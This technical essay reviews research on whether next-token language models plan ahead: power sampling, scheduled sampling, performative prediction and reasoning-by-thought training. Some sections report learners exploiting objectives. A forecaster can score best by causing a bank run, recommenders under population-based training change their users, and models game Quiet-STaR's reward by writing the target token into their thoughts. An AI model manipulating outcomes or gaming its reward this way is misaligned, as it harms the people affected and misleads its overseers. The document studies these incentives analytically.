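P(y) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R(y′))

where the sum covers every possible text y′. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens, so computing this sum directly is hopeless. But the objective is plainly non-myopic, since the score can depend on how the beginning of a text fits its end.

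Suppose that R is the sum of immediate scores r(s, y), one for each token y added to a context s. (If only the finished text has a score, the last token can carry all of it.) Blondel and colleagues prove that exactly the same distribution comes from a next-token predictor with the logits

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

A logit is the raw score that softmax converts into a probability. V(s, y) is the logarithm of the sum, over every possible continuation of the text after y, of the exponential of that continuation's total score. If y ends the text, V is zero. This is a special case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. In the ordinary Bellman equation, an action's value depends on the best future it can lead to, while the soft version includes every future and gives better ones more weight.

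A case with two steps shows how the future changes the first choice. The first token is A or B, and the second is C or D:

| Text | Score of first token | Score of second token | exp(total) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1 | 0 | 2.72 | 20% |
| AD | 1 | 0 | 2.72 | 20% |
| BC | 0 | 2 | 7.39 | 53% |
| BD | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 7% |

If only the immediate scores counted, A would have a probability of 73%. But V is ln(1 + 1) = 0.69 after A and ln(7.39 + 1) = 2.13 after B. Adding V to the immediate scores gives logits of 1.69 for A and 2.13 for B, which softmax turns into 39% and 61%, matching the totals in the table. A predictor with these logits can pick the first token without trying out the second, because the logits already include the value of what follows.

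### What the correspondence leaves open

Blondel and colleagues also prove that a next-token predictor and a whole-text scorer trained on the same data have the same minimum loss and the same distribution at that minimum, so teacher forcing loses nothing in principle. They conclude that the planning failures Bachmann and Nagarajan found come from difficulty reaching the minimum, not from the objective. The later star-graph experiments fit this view, since ordinary transformers learned the puzzle when they had enough examples.

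The proof treats the model as a table with a separate, freely adjustable entry for every context, so the result is about ideal predictors. A bounded network must compute V from the past alone, in one forward pass, even though V may depend on an enormous number of futures. A network that scores whole texts has an easier job because it can read the finished text in both directions. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and leave open how much harder the logits are to learn.

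They give a bound for imperfect predictors. If every logit is within ε of its correct value, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions over texts of up to T tokens is at most 2Tε. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20 nats, which is a weak guarantee. They also show that a transformer can make ε as small as desired, but its width has to grow with the vocabulary, and the result doesn't cover whether training would find that transformer. In experiments with vocabularies and texts small enough to compute every sum exactly, the two kinds of model reached the same minimum, with nearly identical losses throughout training.

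The equation also doesn't show that a trained model keeps a separate estimate of the future. Adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the immediate scores that the equation assigns at that position and the one before. The same probabilities therefore fit many ways of dividing the score between present and future. For a model trained on human text, the whole-text score reflects how common a text is. Favouring good texts requires a different score, and the trained logits don't contain the sums that go with it.

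### Raising whole texts to a power

One possible score uses only the model's own probabilities. The power distribution raises each complete text's probability to a power α greater than 1 and renormalises, which makes likely texts likelier at the expense of unlikely ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed it as a target for reasoning tasks, in response to evidence that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on answers that were already likely.

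Lowering the temperature looks like the same operation, but it raises the probabilities of single tokens to the power and renormalises at every step. Suppose the first token is a with a probability of 0.4 or b with a probability of 0.6. Only one continuation can follow a, while six equally likely ones can follow b. There are therefore seven complete texts, one with a probability of 0.4 and six with 0.1 each. With a power of 2, the two methods give a these probabilities:

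- Low temperature: 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31
- Power distribution: 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 0.73

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of b's continuations and then squares the total. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text before adding, so b counts for less because its probability is divided among many continuations. If b had only two equally likely continuations, the squared probabilities would add up to 0.18, and b would still be favoured.

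Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the two methods differ by exactly one factor for each token. The power distribution multiplies the low-temperature weight of token y by

F(y) = Σ P(future | y)^α

summed over all the futures that could follow y. In the example, F is 1² = 1 for a and 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 for b. The weights become 0.16 × 1 and 0.36 × 1/6, which gives 0.16 and 0.06 as before. In the notation of Blondel and colleagues, the immediate score here is α times the log-probability of the token, and ln F is the future term V.

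If α is 1, the probabilities of the futures add up to 1, so F is 1 for every token and ordinary sampling needs no correction. When α is higher, F measures how concentrated the probability is on a few futures, which the next-token probabilities don't show. The target can therefore favour a less likely token if the text after it is more predictable, which makes the target non-myopic in a way that next-token loss is not.

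Ji and colleagues give a small example of how this could help with reasoning. A model that has to add 2 and 2 starts with a plan 40% of the time and a guess 60% of the time. It is right 95% of the time after the plan and 55% after the guess, and each case has only one possible wrong answer. Ordinary sampling is right 71% of the time. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling starts with the guess 84% of the time and is right 74% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution with the same power starts with the plan 55% of the time and is right 86% of the time.

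### Karan and Du's sampling algorithm

Computing F exactly would take a sum over every possible future. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts. Their sampler builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072, and uses a power of 4:

1. Write the next block by ordinary generation at a temperature of 1/4.
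2. Pick a random position anywhere in the answer so far, keep everything before it, and write the rest again up to the end of the current block.
3. Compute the ratio [P(new)^α × Q(old)] / [P(old)^α × Q(new)]. P is the model's probability for the text, and Q is the probability of writing the replaced part at the lower temperature.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, keep the new version. Otherwise, keep it with a probability equal to the ratio.
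5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then go on to the next block.

The Q terms correct for the fact that the rewriting procedure produces some texts more often than others. In the example with a and b, suppose the power is 2 and every rewrite starts from the first token and uses ordinary sampling. If the current text begins with b, the sampler proposes a 40% of the time. The ratio is (0.4² × 0.1) / (0.1² × 0.4) = 4, so it always accepts. If the current text begins with a, it proposes a text with b 60% of the time but accepts only a quarter of these proposals, so it switches 15% of the time. In the long run, the switches in each direction have to balance, which happens when a has a probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15) ≈ 0.73. This is the probability of a under the power distribution, which the sampler reaches without computing F.

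The method is exact only in the limit of infinitely many rewrites, and Karan and Du note that the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of a text. In their tests, accuracy levelled off at about ten rewrites per block. At that setting, an average answer of 679 tokens required generating almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. If the block size stays the same, the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer ten times as long would take a hundred times as many.

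### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared the sampler with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same starting models. The GRPO training used competition mathematics problems from the same collection as MATH500. HumanEval consists of 164 short programming problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
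|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On the mathematics test, power sampling achieved about 87% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, without further training or checking the answers. But lowering the temperature alone achieved 54% to 67% of that improvement. Considering whole sequences added another 5.8 points for one model and 7.8 for the other.

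The programming results are less impressive than they look, because the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. Power sampling's largest lead over reinforcement learning in Karan and Du's results was 59.8 points, for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on HumanEval. The base model scored 21.3%. Reinforcement learning reduced that to 13.4%, while sampling at low temperature raised it to 58.5% and power sampling raised it to 73.2%.

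Power sampling has a clearer advantage when a model can make several attempts. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) reports later tests in which power sampling solved about 98% of MATH500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with about 90% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had made that model's answers less varied.

The sampler leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the network remains a one-token reasoner. The sampler compares whole texts, which the network does not do, by generating alternatives and checking how likely each one is. In effect, it uses extra computation during generation to estimate the future term that the logits lack for this target.

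### Faster samplers

Ji and colleagues' method estimates F before choosing what to write. In the basic form, the model takes its eight most probable next tokens and writes eight trial continuations for each. The average of P(future)^(α − 1) over a token's continuations estimates F for that token. The method then divides one noisy estimate by another, which introduces a bias that they reduce with a standard statistical correction. Their practical version does this for blocks of text instead of single tokens. It was about 2.5 to 11 times faster than Karan and Du's sampler, and slightly more accurate on all three tests with each of the three main models.

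Azizi and colleagues instead let the effect of F show up as the text develops. Their method writes 64 candidate answers in parallel at the lower temperature and gives each a weight. Every so often, if a few candidates hold most of the weight, it copies high-weight candidates and drops low-weight ones. In the example with a and b, 31% of the candidates start with a and 69% with b at the lower temperature. At the next token, each b candidate's weight falls to a sixth of each a candidate's, which raises a's share of the total weight to 73%.

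On MATH500, this method took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation, while Karan and Du's sampler took 16 to 28 times as long on the same hardware. The method still requires a lot of computation, because the network processes 64 answers instead of one. It is fast because a graphics processor can work on them all at once.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (the same main title as Karan and Du's paper), kept the original algorithm but changed where it starts rewriting. If the first ten tokens of a 1,000-token answer set the proof strategy, a random starting position is early enough to change that strategy only about 1% of the time, so most rewrites change only details. Zhou and colleagues start where the model's uncertainty about the next token has suddenly increased, since this often marks a decision. When they rewrote answers 16 times from such positions,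 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% from positions with little or no increase.

They also prove that in a simplified, nearly symmetrical tree of possible answers, the number of rewrites needed grows with the number of decisions. If the starting positions are random, it can grow with the number of tokens. Their method scored higher than the original in all 20 combinations of five models and four tests, by 0.1 to 5.9 points.

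### How solid are the gains?

Some of the original gains shrank when other researchers repeated the comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that Karan and Du's sampler did no better than ordinary sampling on GPQA Diamond with Qwen2.5-7B, where both scored 29.4%. Low-temperature sampling did slightly better than the sampler on that test with four of their five models.

Baseline scores also vary a lot between papers. Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% on HumanEval for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B, nearly twice Karan and Du's 32.9% for ordinary sampling and also above their score with power sampling. Differences in prompts or in how the evaluation extracts code from answers could explain this. If so, part of the reported improvement on programming may come from tidier output instead of better reasoning.

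A simpler method can do as well. Ji and colleagues tested majority voting, in which the model writes 16 separate answers and the most common final answer is chosen. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting scored 78.9%, above both their own sampler (75.8%) and reinforcement learning (78.5%). This result shows that a method can make good use of extra samples without favouring likely texts, although voting did worse than their sampler in the other eight comparisons.

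All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used about 7 billion. Models that have already learned to reason at length may gain less, or get worse. Azizi and colleagues tested one such model, Qwen3-4B, and found that Karan and Du's sampler scored slightly below ordinary sampling on HumanEval. They think strong sharpening from the first token makes the model finish its reasoning too early. Their own method, which raises the power gradually over the first 100 tokens, improved on ordinary sampling in all four tests.

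### When the likeliest text is wrong

The power distribution favours texts the model considers likely, so it can only help where likely texts also tend to be right. The most likely text may be nonsense, like the earlier run of repeated "a"s that was 100,000 times as probable as a sensible story. A power of 4 would raise that ratio to 10²⁰. The samplers probably avoid such text because they rarely propose it, so they may work partly because they don't fully reach the power distribution they are meant to sample from.

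Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, argue that the likelihood of the output leaves out useful information, so their method also measures how many layers the network goes through before its intermediate predictions become confident. Among 16 answers to each MATH500 problem, this tended to happen slightly later for the correct ones. Accuracy was 17% in the group of answers with the earliest confidence and 41% in the group with the latest. The measure distinguishes right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, but adding it to the target of Karan and Du's sampler improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and test, by a median of about four points.

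The parity models trained by Tsilivis and colleagues show how likelihood can favour the wrong text. A model that saw the working in 25% of its training texts gives the long, correct answer a probability of 0.25 and each of the two short guesses 0.375. With a power of 4, the long answer's share falls to

0.25⁴ / (0.25⁴ + 2 × 0.375⁴) ≈ 9%

and accuracy falls from 62.5% to about 54%. If 40% of the training texts show the working, the long answer is the likeliest single text. The same power then raises its share to 61%, and accuracy rises from 70% to 81%. The sampler makes the model use a good method more often only if the method already leads to the most probable texts.

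Rewards for correct answers don't have this limitation. Blondel and colleagues explain that when reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, its ideal result multiplies each text's original probability by exp(reward) and renormalises. Power sampling has the same form, but replaces the reward with (α − 1) times the text's own log-probability. Developers can also train on this log-probability reward directly. In the parity example, where 25% of texts show the working, training on only the correct answers raises that share to 40%, while power sampling with α = 4 cuts it to 9%. The results differ because checking the answers adds information that the model's own probabilities don't contain.

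## What changes when a model's own outputs enter its training data?

If a model's output can't change the text it is scored on, next-token loss doesn't reward the model for making later text easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules relies on a similar assumption, stated explicitly by McCarthy in 1956, that neither the forecaster nor the person who asked for the forecast can influence the event. The assumption fails when a model's text becomes part of its own training data. Whether the model is then rewarded for making later text easier to predict depends on how the training procedure uses scores to update the weights.

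### Scheduled sampling

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) tried to prepare networks for their own mistakes. At each position during training, the network receives the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise receives a token sampled from its own prediction. The target is always the next token of the original text. Training starts with ε at or near 1, which amounts to teacher forcing, and gradually lowers it.

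Scheduled sampling raised an image-captioning network's BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. The method also helped Bengio and colleagues win a captioning contest in 2015. But a network that always received its own samples as input during training scored only 11.2. Replacing true tokens with words picked uniformly at random gave 29.2, so some of the gain may have come from the noise.

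Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the procedure trains the model toward the wrong distribution. In the earlier made-up language, 60% of texts are an A followed by a digit and 40% are "Bx". If the true text is "Bx" but the model samples A as the first character, the target is still x, so the network learns to predict x after A, although "Ax" never occurs in the language.

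If ε is one half, the best prediction after A gives x a probability of 20%, and the best prediction after B gives the digits 30%. The model then writes an impossible text 24% of the time. As ε approaches zero, this rises to 48%, because the second character no longer depends on the first. For texts of two symbols, Huszár writes the objective as

KL(P₁ ‖ Q₁) + ε · E_{z∼P₁} KL(P₂|z ‖ Q₂|z) + (1 − ε) · E_{z∼Q₁} KL(P₂ ‖ Q₂|z)

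where P is the true distribution, Q is the model's, and z is the first symbol. The middle term is lowest when the model has the true probabilities for the second symbol after each z. The last term is lowest when the model ignores z and predicts how common each second symbol is overall. Any ε below 1 therefore produces a compromise, however much data the model trains on. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposed a different remedy, agrees with this criticism. Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling did well in practice partly because training stopped before it reached the optimum.

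The last term also slightly rewards steering, because it averages over first symbols that the model chose. With ε at one half, the whole expression is lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 61% instead of 60%, because the distorted predictions add slightly less to it after A. But Bengio and colleagues treated each sampled token as a fixed input and passed no gradient through the choice, which they left for future work. Their version of scheduled sampling therefore distorted the network's predictions without rewarding it for choosing tokens that lowered its later loss.

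### When a forecast changes its outcome

A model's output can also change the targets it is trying to predict. Researchers call this performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020), which gave it a general mathematical framework. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later work with the same main title, gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can be self-negating because drivers who hear about a forecast jam may take another road.

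Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. If the newspaper gives a run a probability of p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The expected losses below follow from this formula and the logarithmic score behind next-token loss.

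| Forecast of a run | True chance after the forecast | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The first three forecasts are fixed points, meaning each is accurate once readers have reacted to it. An accurate forecast of 60% still has twice the expected loss of an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%, because the outcome is less certain. A forecast of about 97% is slightly wrong but has the lowest loss, because it makes a run almost certain. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore do best by causing a run.

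This problem extends beyond the logarithmic score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only accurate forecast does not get the best score. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation in a model with two outcomes. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that keeps the error of the best-scoring forecast as small as they like, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the world reacts to the forecast. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

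Accuracy wouldn't be enough to make the forecasts good, either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that accurate prediction is always possible when predictions influence the outcomes they predict, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, a 90% forecast of a bank run is accurate only because it frightens the bank's customers.

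### Repeated fitting and gradients through the loop

When the world changes, developers usually fit a new model to new data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which developers optimise the model, then the data shifts once people use it. In the bank example, each new forecast equals the frequency of runs that the last forecast produced. A first forecast of 50% leads to a second of 47.6%, and later ones fall towards 10%, whereas a first forecast of 70% leads to a second of 71.8%, and later ones rise towards 90%.

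Both sequences end at a forecast that is easy to get right, but repeated fitting doesn't select it for that reason. The starting point and the readers' reactions determine where the process ends, and it never reaches 97%, which would score better. In other cases, repeated fitting ends where the outcome is least predictable. For example, if a forecast p of a traffic jam makes the true chance 0.9 − 0.8p, repeated fitting settles at 50%.

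Ordinary gradient training works the same way. The model makes a forecast, an outcome follows, and the gradient measures how a different forecast would have scored on that same outcome, without accounting for how a different forecast might have changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, on average, each update moves the forecast towards the true probabilities that result from the current forecast. If training converges, it converges to a fixed point.

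Other training methods reward a model for steering the outcome it predicts. Policy-gradient training, the basis of much reinforcement learning, samples different forecasts, scores each one after the world has reacted, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This would push the newspaper's forecast towards 97%, at least if it started close enough. A search over training settings can have the same effect if it compares total scores over many rounds, even when every round uses ordinary gradients.

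### Experiments on exploiting the shift

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner's own behaviour changes its data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners exploit this. For instance, a news site's recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

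In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero. Zero is the best guess for both, but a guess above 0.5 for one number removes all the variation in the other at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and, if the other number's variance is 1, reduces the expected squared error at the next step by 1.

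Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made guesses that raised their immediate loss but lowered it later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made such guesses, although the loss function was the same. Selection favoured learners that had already received the later benefit, which gradient descent did not take into account.

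A second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that each learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by a full point. The learners used a policy gradient with a discount factor of zero, so each action got credit only for its immediate reward. Trained this way alone, they defected as intended, but many cooperated when population-based training selected among them. Learners also cooperated when a second policy gradient adjusted them according to their total reward over several rounds.

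Selection favored cooperation even when it was based on the score from a single round, because a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so tends to score higher. A similar correlation distorted the estimates in Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action. Q-learning kept cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without any outer selection, though only after Krueger and colleagues had chosen starting conditions that made this possible.

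They could largely prevent the behaviour in both tests by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner received the benefit of each sacrifice. This didn't help in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender whose users became more interested in the articles they saw. Selecting recommenders by accuracy made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Above 60% accuracy, the selected recommenders changed their users more than equally accurate unselected ones did. The simulation guaranteed some change even without selection, so only this difference is evidence that selection rewarded changing users.

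The equivalent for language models would be a developer comparing successive versions by how well they predict text that those versions have influenced, instead of a fixed collection of human text.

### Retraining on a model's own text

Suppose human writers include the helpful step S from the earlier examples 10% of the time, and a model writes it 20% of the time. If the next training set is half human text and half the model's own, S appears in 15% of it. The next model matches that rate, and its successor, trained on the same kind of mix, writes S 12.5% of the time. If the training set contains only the model's text, the rate stays at 20%, apart from chance. The fact that S makes the answer easier to predict does not raise its rate in either case.

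Text can still become more predictable over successive rounds for reasons that don't depend on what follows each word or phrase. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 samples. If it is absent, a model that matched those samples exactly would never write it again. Low-temperature sampling has a stronger effect. If a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each round trains on samples drawn at a temperature of one half, the first word's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

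Filtering a model's outputs can reward behaviour that the training loss does not. If people publish only a model's correct answers, training on them selects for correctness and makes helpful steps more common, as it did in the parity task. A filter that kept only text to which a model assigned high probability would select directly for predictability, and a model trained on that text could learn to favour tokens that lead to text that is easy to predict.

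*On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a practical use of this kind of retraining. The lab wanted to teach the assistant model Qwen3-8B about internal company documents without the model losing its ability to hold a conversation. It trained the model on a mix of the documents and Qwen3-8B's own replies to general chat prompts. These replies preserved the model's chat skills better than replies from the larger Qwen3-32B did. This is what we would expect from copying, since training a model on its own samples reinforces what it already does.

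### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own outputs. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token. Like scheduled sampling, the method exposes the student to its own mistakes, but it avoids Huszár's objection because the teacher scores each token in the context that the student wrote. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have used it.

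The grade for a token y_t, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives it, is

A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_T and π_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, x is the task, and y_<t is the student's text so far. The grade is positive if the teacher thinks the token more likely than the student does. Averaged over the student's samples, it equals minus the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π_S ‖ π_T). Huszár had favoured this direction in principle but thought it impractical, because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes. A teacher model supplies a substitute.

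Thinking Machines Lab started with a student model that had already been trained to imitate 400,000 answers and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab also cites a comparison by the Qwen developers, in which distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920.

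Whether this training rewards steering depends on how far ahead credit extends. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) defines its objective as a divergence over whole sequences but credits each token with A_t alone. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) likewise keeps the distribution of student-written contexts fixed when calculating the gradient, and reports that recent open models use this form. Thinking Machines Lab sets the discount factor to zero, so the student optimises each token "with no consideration for future tokens." The lab considers higher values more mathematically correct but found that they didn't improve performance.

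The fuller version would reward a limited student for steering toward text on which it agrees with the teacher, which is not necessarily predictable text. Suppose the teacher writes S 10% of the time, and the student matches the teacher perfectly after S but diverges from it by 1 nat otherwise. The total divergence is then lowest when the student writes S about 23% of the time. With a discount factor of zero, the target remains 10%. The reward for steering also disappears if the student can match the teacher everywhere.

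*OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects a different omission. Developers usually treat the grade as a fixed number, although it depends on the student's weights, and this leaves out a term. For reverse divergence, the missing term averages to zero. For two other measures of the difference between student and teacher, leaving it out made training collapse, and restoring it raised accuracy on a tool-use test from zero to about 60%. The correction still credits each token only for its immediate grade, so it doesn't introduce a reward for steering.

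The published results look like copying. In an experiment by LMSYS (2026), which develops open-source software for language models, a student model trained without any reward for correct answers adopted its teacher's shorter reasoning and performed as well as before. The student didn't need to discover that shorter text scores better, because the teacher already wrote that way. Even if a student's text became less varied than its teacher's, that wouldn't show whether the student had done more than copy. As *Muted Distillation* explains, reverse divergence penalises a student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but not for leaving out some of the teacher's alternatives.

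None of these experiments measured whether a model favours tokens because they make later text easier to predict. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a small student under a teacher with known probabilities. One copy would have a discount factor of zero, and the other would receive full credit for later grades. The teacher would use two opening tokens equally often, one followed by text the student can easily match and the other by text it can't. If only the second copy came to prefer the token that leads to easier text, credit for later tokens would be the likely cause.

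## What happens when a model's own intermediate tokens are scored by what follows?

habryka's clearest example of an n-token reasoner was a model whose training credits the tokens of its chain of thought only for what comes after them. Researchers have built such systems in two main ways. Some judge the intermediate tokens by how well the model then predicts ordinary text, and others by whether the model reaches a correct answer.

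### Thinking before the next word

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trained the open model Mistral 7B to write a short thought after every token of a web page. The model writes several thoughts at each position and predicts the true text after each one. Training makes a thought more probable if it raised the probability of the true text by more than the average thought did. A small extra network controls how much a thought can change the prediction, because thoughts early in training mostly make the predictions worse.

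Zelikman and colleagues give the example of a text about making magnesium nitride, which breaks off after "magnesium nitride can be". The model wrote a thought that began to recall the chemical equation, and then gave a higher probability to the true continuation, "formed by heating the metal". The first word, "formed", carries little information about the chemistry, so a reward based on that word alone would have missed most of the thought's value. They therefore score each thought on several true tokens, and call this loss "non-myopic".

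They still feed in the true text while scoring the later tokens. They expected that a model that sampled those tokens itself would learn to partly ignore what came before, which is the problem Huszár had found with scheduled sampling. They also point out that thoughts can help only a bounded predictor, not an ideal one.

After training on mathematical web pages, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions, although it had not been trained on either task. These figures compare it with the original model, which used much less computation. Thoughts helped mostly with tokens that were hard to predict and made little difference to the average token. In several runs, accuracy on the test questions eventually fell as training continued.

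The extra computation continues after training, since a model that writes a 16-token thought at every position generates 16 hidden tokens for each visible one. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to remove this extra computation by shifting the model in stages from thinking at every token to ordinary next-token prediction, with reinforcement learning in the last stage.

### Three rewards for the same thought

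Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which treats each next token as a question with a right answer. The model writes eight thoughts at a position, each ending in a single guess. A guess scores 1 if it exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends at a token boundary in that text, and 0 otherwise.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, scores thoughts using probabilities instead of guesses. It rewards a thought by how much the thought raises the log-probability of the true next token, compared with a copy of the model that doesn't think. After each update, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the trained model.

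Suppose that a thought raises the probability of the true next token from 0.2 to 0.6. The three methods reward it as follows:

| Method | Reward for the thought | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | ln p(true tokens, given the thought) − ln(average of p over all sampled thoughts) | 0.41, if the only other thought left the probability at 0.2 |
| RPT | 1 if the guess is right, 0 if it is wrong | 0.6 on average |
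| RLP | ln p(true token, given the thought) − ln p(true token, without a thought) | ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |

Ordinary next-token loss would never reward the thought for this gain of 1.1 nats. The thought isn't in the training text, so its first word would count as a bad prediction of what the author wrote next.

RLP samples 16 thoughts for each position, but four are enough to show the update. If the four thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their rewards are 1.10, 0.41, 0 and −0.69, with an average of 0.20. RLP subtracts the average from each reward and multiplies by 4/3 to correct for the small sample, which gives 1.19, 0.27, −0.27 and −1.19. Training then makes every token in the first thought more probable, including any that contributed nothing. If all four thoughts had made the prediction worse, training would still make the least harmful one more probable.

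None of these rewards gives the model an incentive to steer the text. The training text already fixes the true token, so a thought can only earn more by improving the forecast. In the earlier example with the helpful step S, a thought just before where S may appear earns the most if it leads the model to give S a probability of 10%. But a thought just before the answer can contain the same working as S every time. If that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.99, RLP rewards the thought with 0.68 nats. These models are therefore trained as n-token reasoners in their thoughts and as one-token reasoners in the text they predict.

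### Guesses and forecasts

RPT's reward weakens the incentive to give accurate probabilities. A model's average reward is the probability that its guess matches the true token, so it does best by always guessing the most likely token.

RLP keeps the logarithmic score, which doesn't reward exaggeration. However, it applies its updates only to the thought tokens and has no ordinary next-token loss, so it trains the final prediction only indirectly, through the weights that the thoughts and the prediction share. Quiet-STaR does include a next-token loss.

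*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) argues that such rewards are only a proxy for good reasoning, because most text can continue in several valid ways. If an author calls a proof "simple" and the model predicts "easy", RPT gives the model no reward.

Thoughts may also improve a prediction without much reasoning. Dong and colleagues say that models tend to exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by putting the target token in the thought. Since the model writes its thought before it sees the target, this amounts to guessing the next word twice. In a similar example from Zelikman and colleagues, the model's thought before the words "trickiest for students" was "in some sense - to be the more difficult", which nearly continues the sentence.

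### How much did thinking add?

Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. They used RPT to train it on solutions to competition mathematics problems, using only positions where a smaller model was uncertain about the next token. Before this training, the model was much less accurate when it thought before predicting. On the easiest of three test sets, it predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly without thinking and 3.3% with thinking. After training, it predicted 45.1% correctly with thinking. On the hardest set, the original model without thinking scored 20.4%, and the trained model with thinking scored 23.8%.

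These gains of three or four percentage points over direct prediction came after 1,000 updates, each with 256 positions and eight thoughts per position, or about two million thoughts in total. Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same texts, which lowered accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems from 51.2% to 10.7%, while RPT raised it to 56.3%. The comparison favors RPT because it doesn't match the two methods for computation, and because training on short solutions alone probably made the other model stop reasoning at length.

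Hatamizadeh and colleagues did match the computation. They trained a base model with 1.7 billion parameters and measured its average score on mathematics and science tests:

| Further training | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.2% |
| Next-token loss, same amount of text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Next-token loss, same estimated computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
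| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

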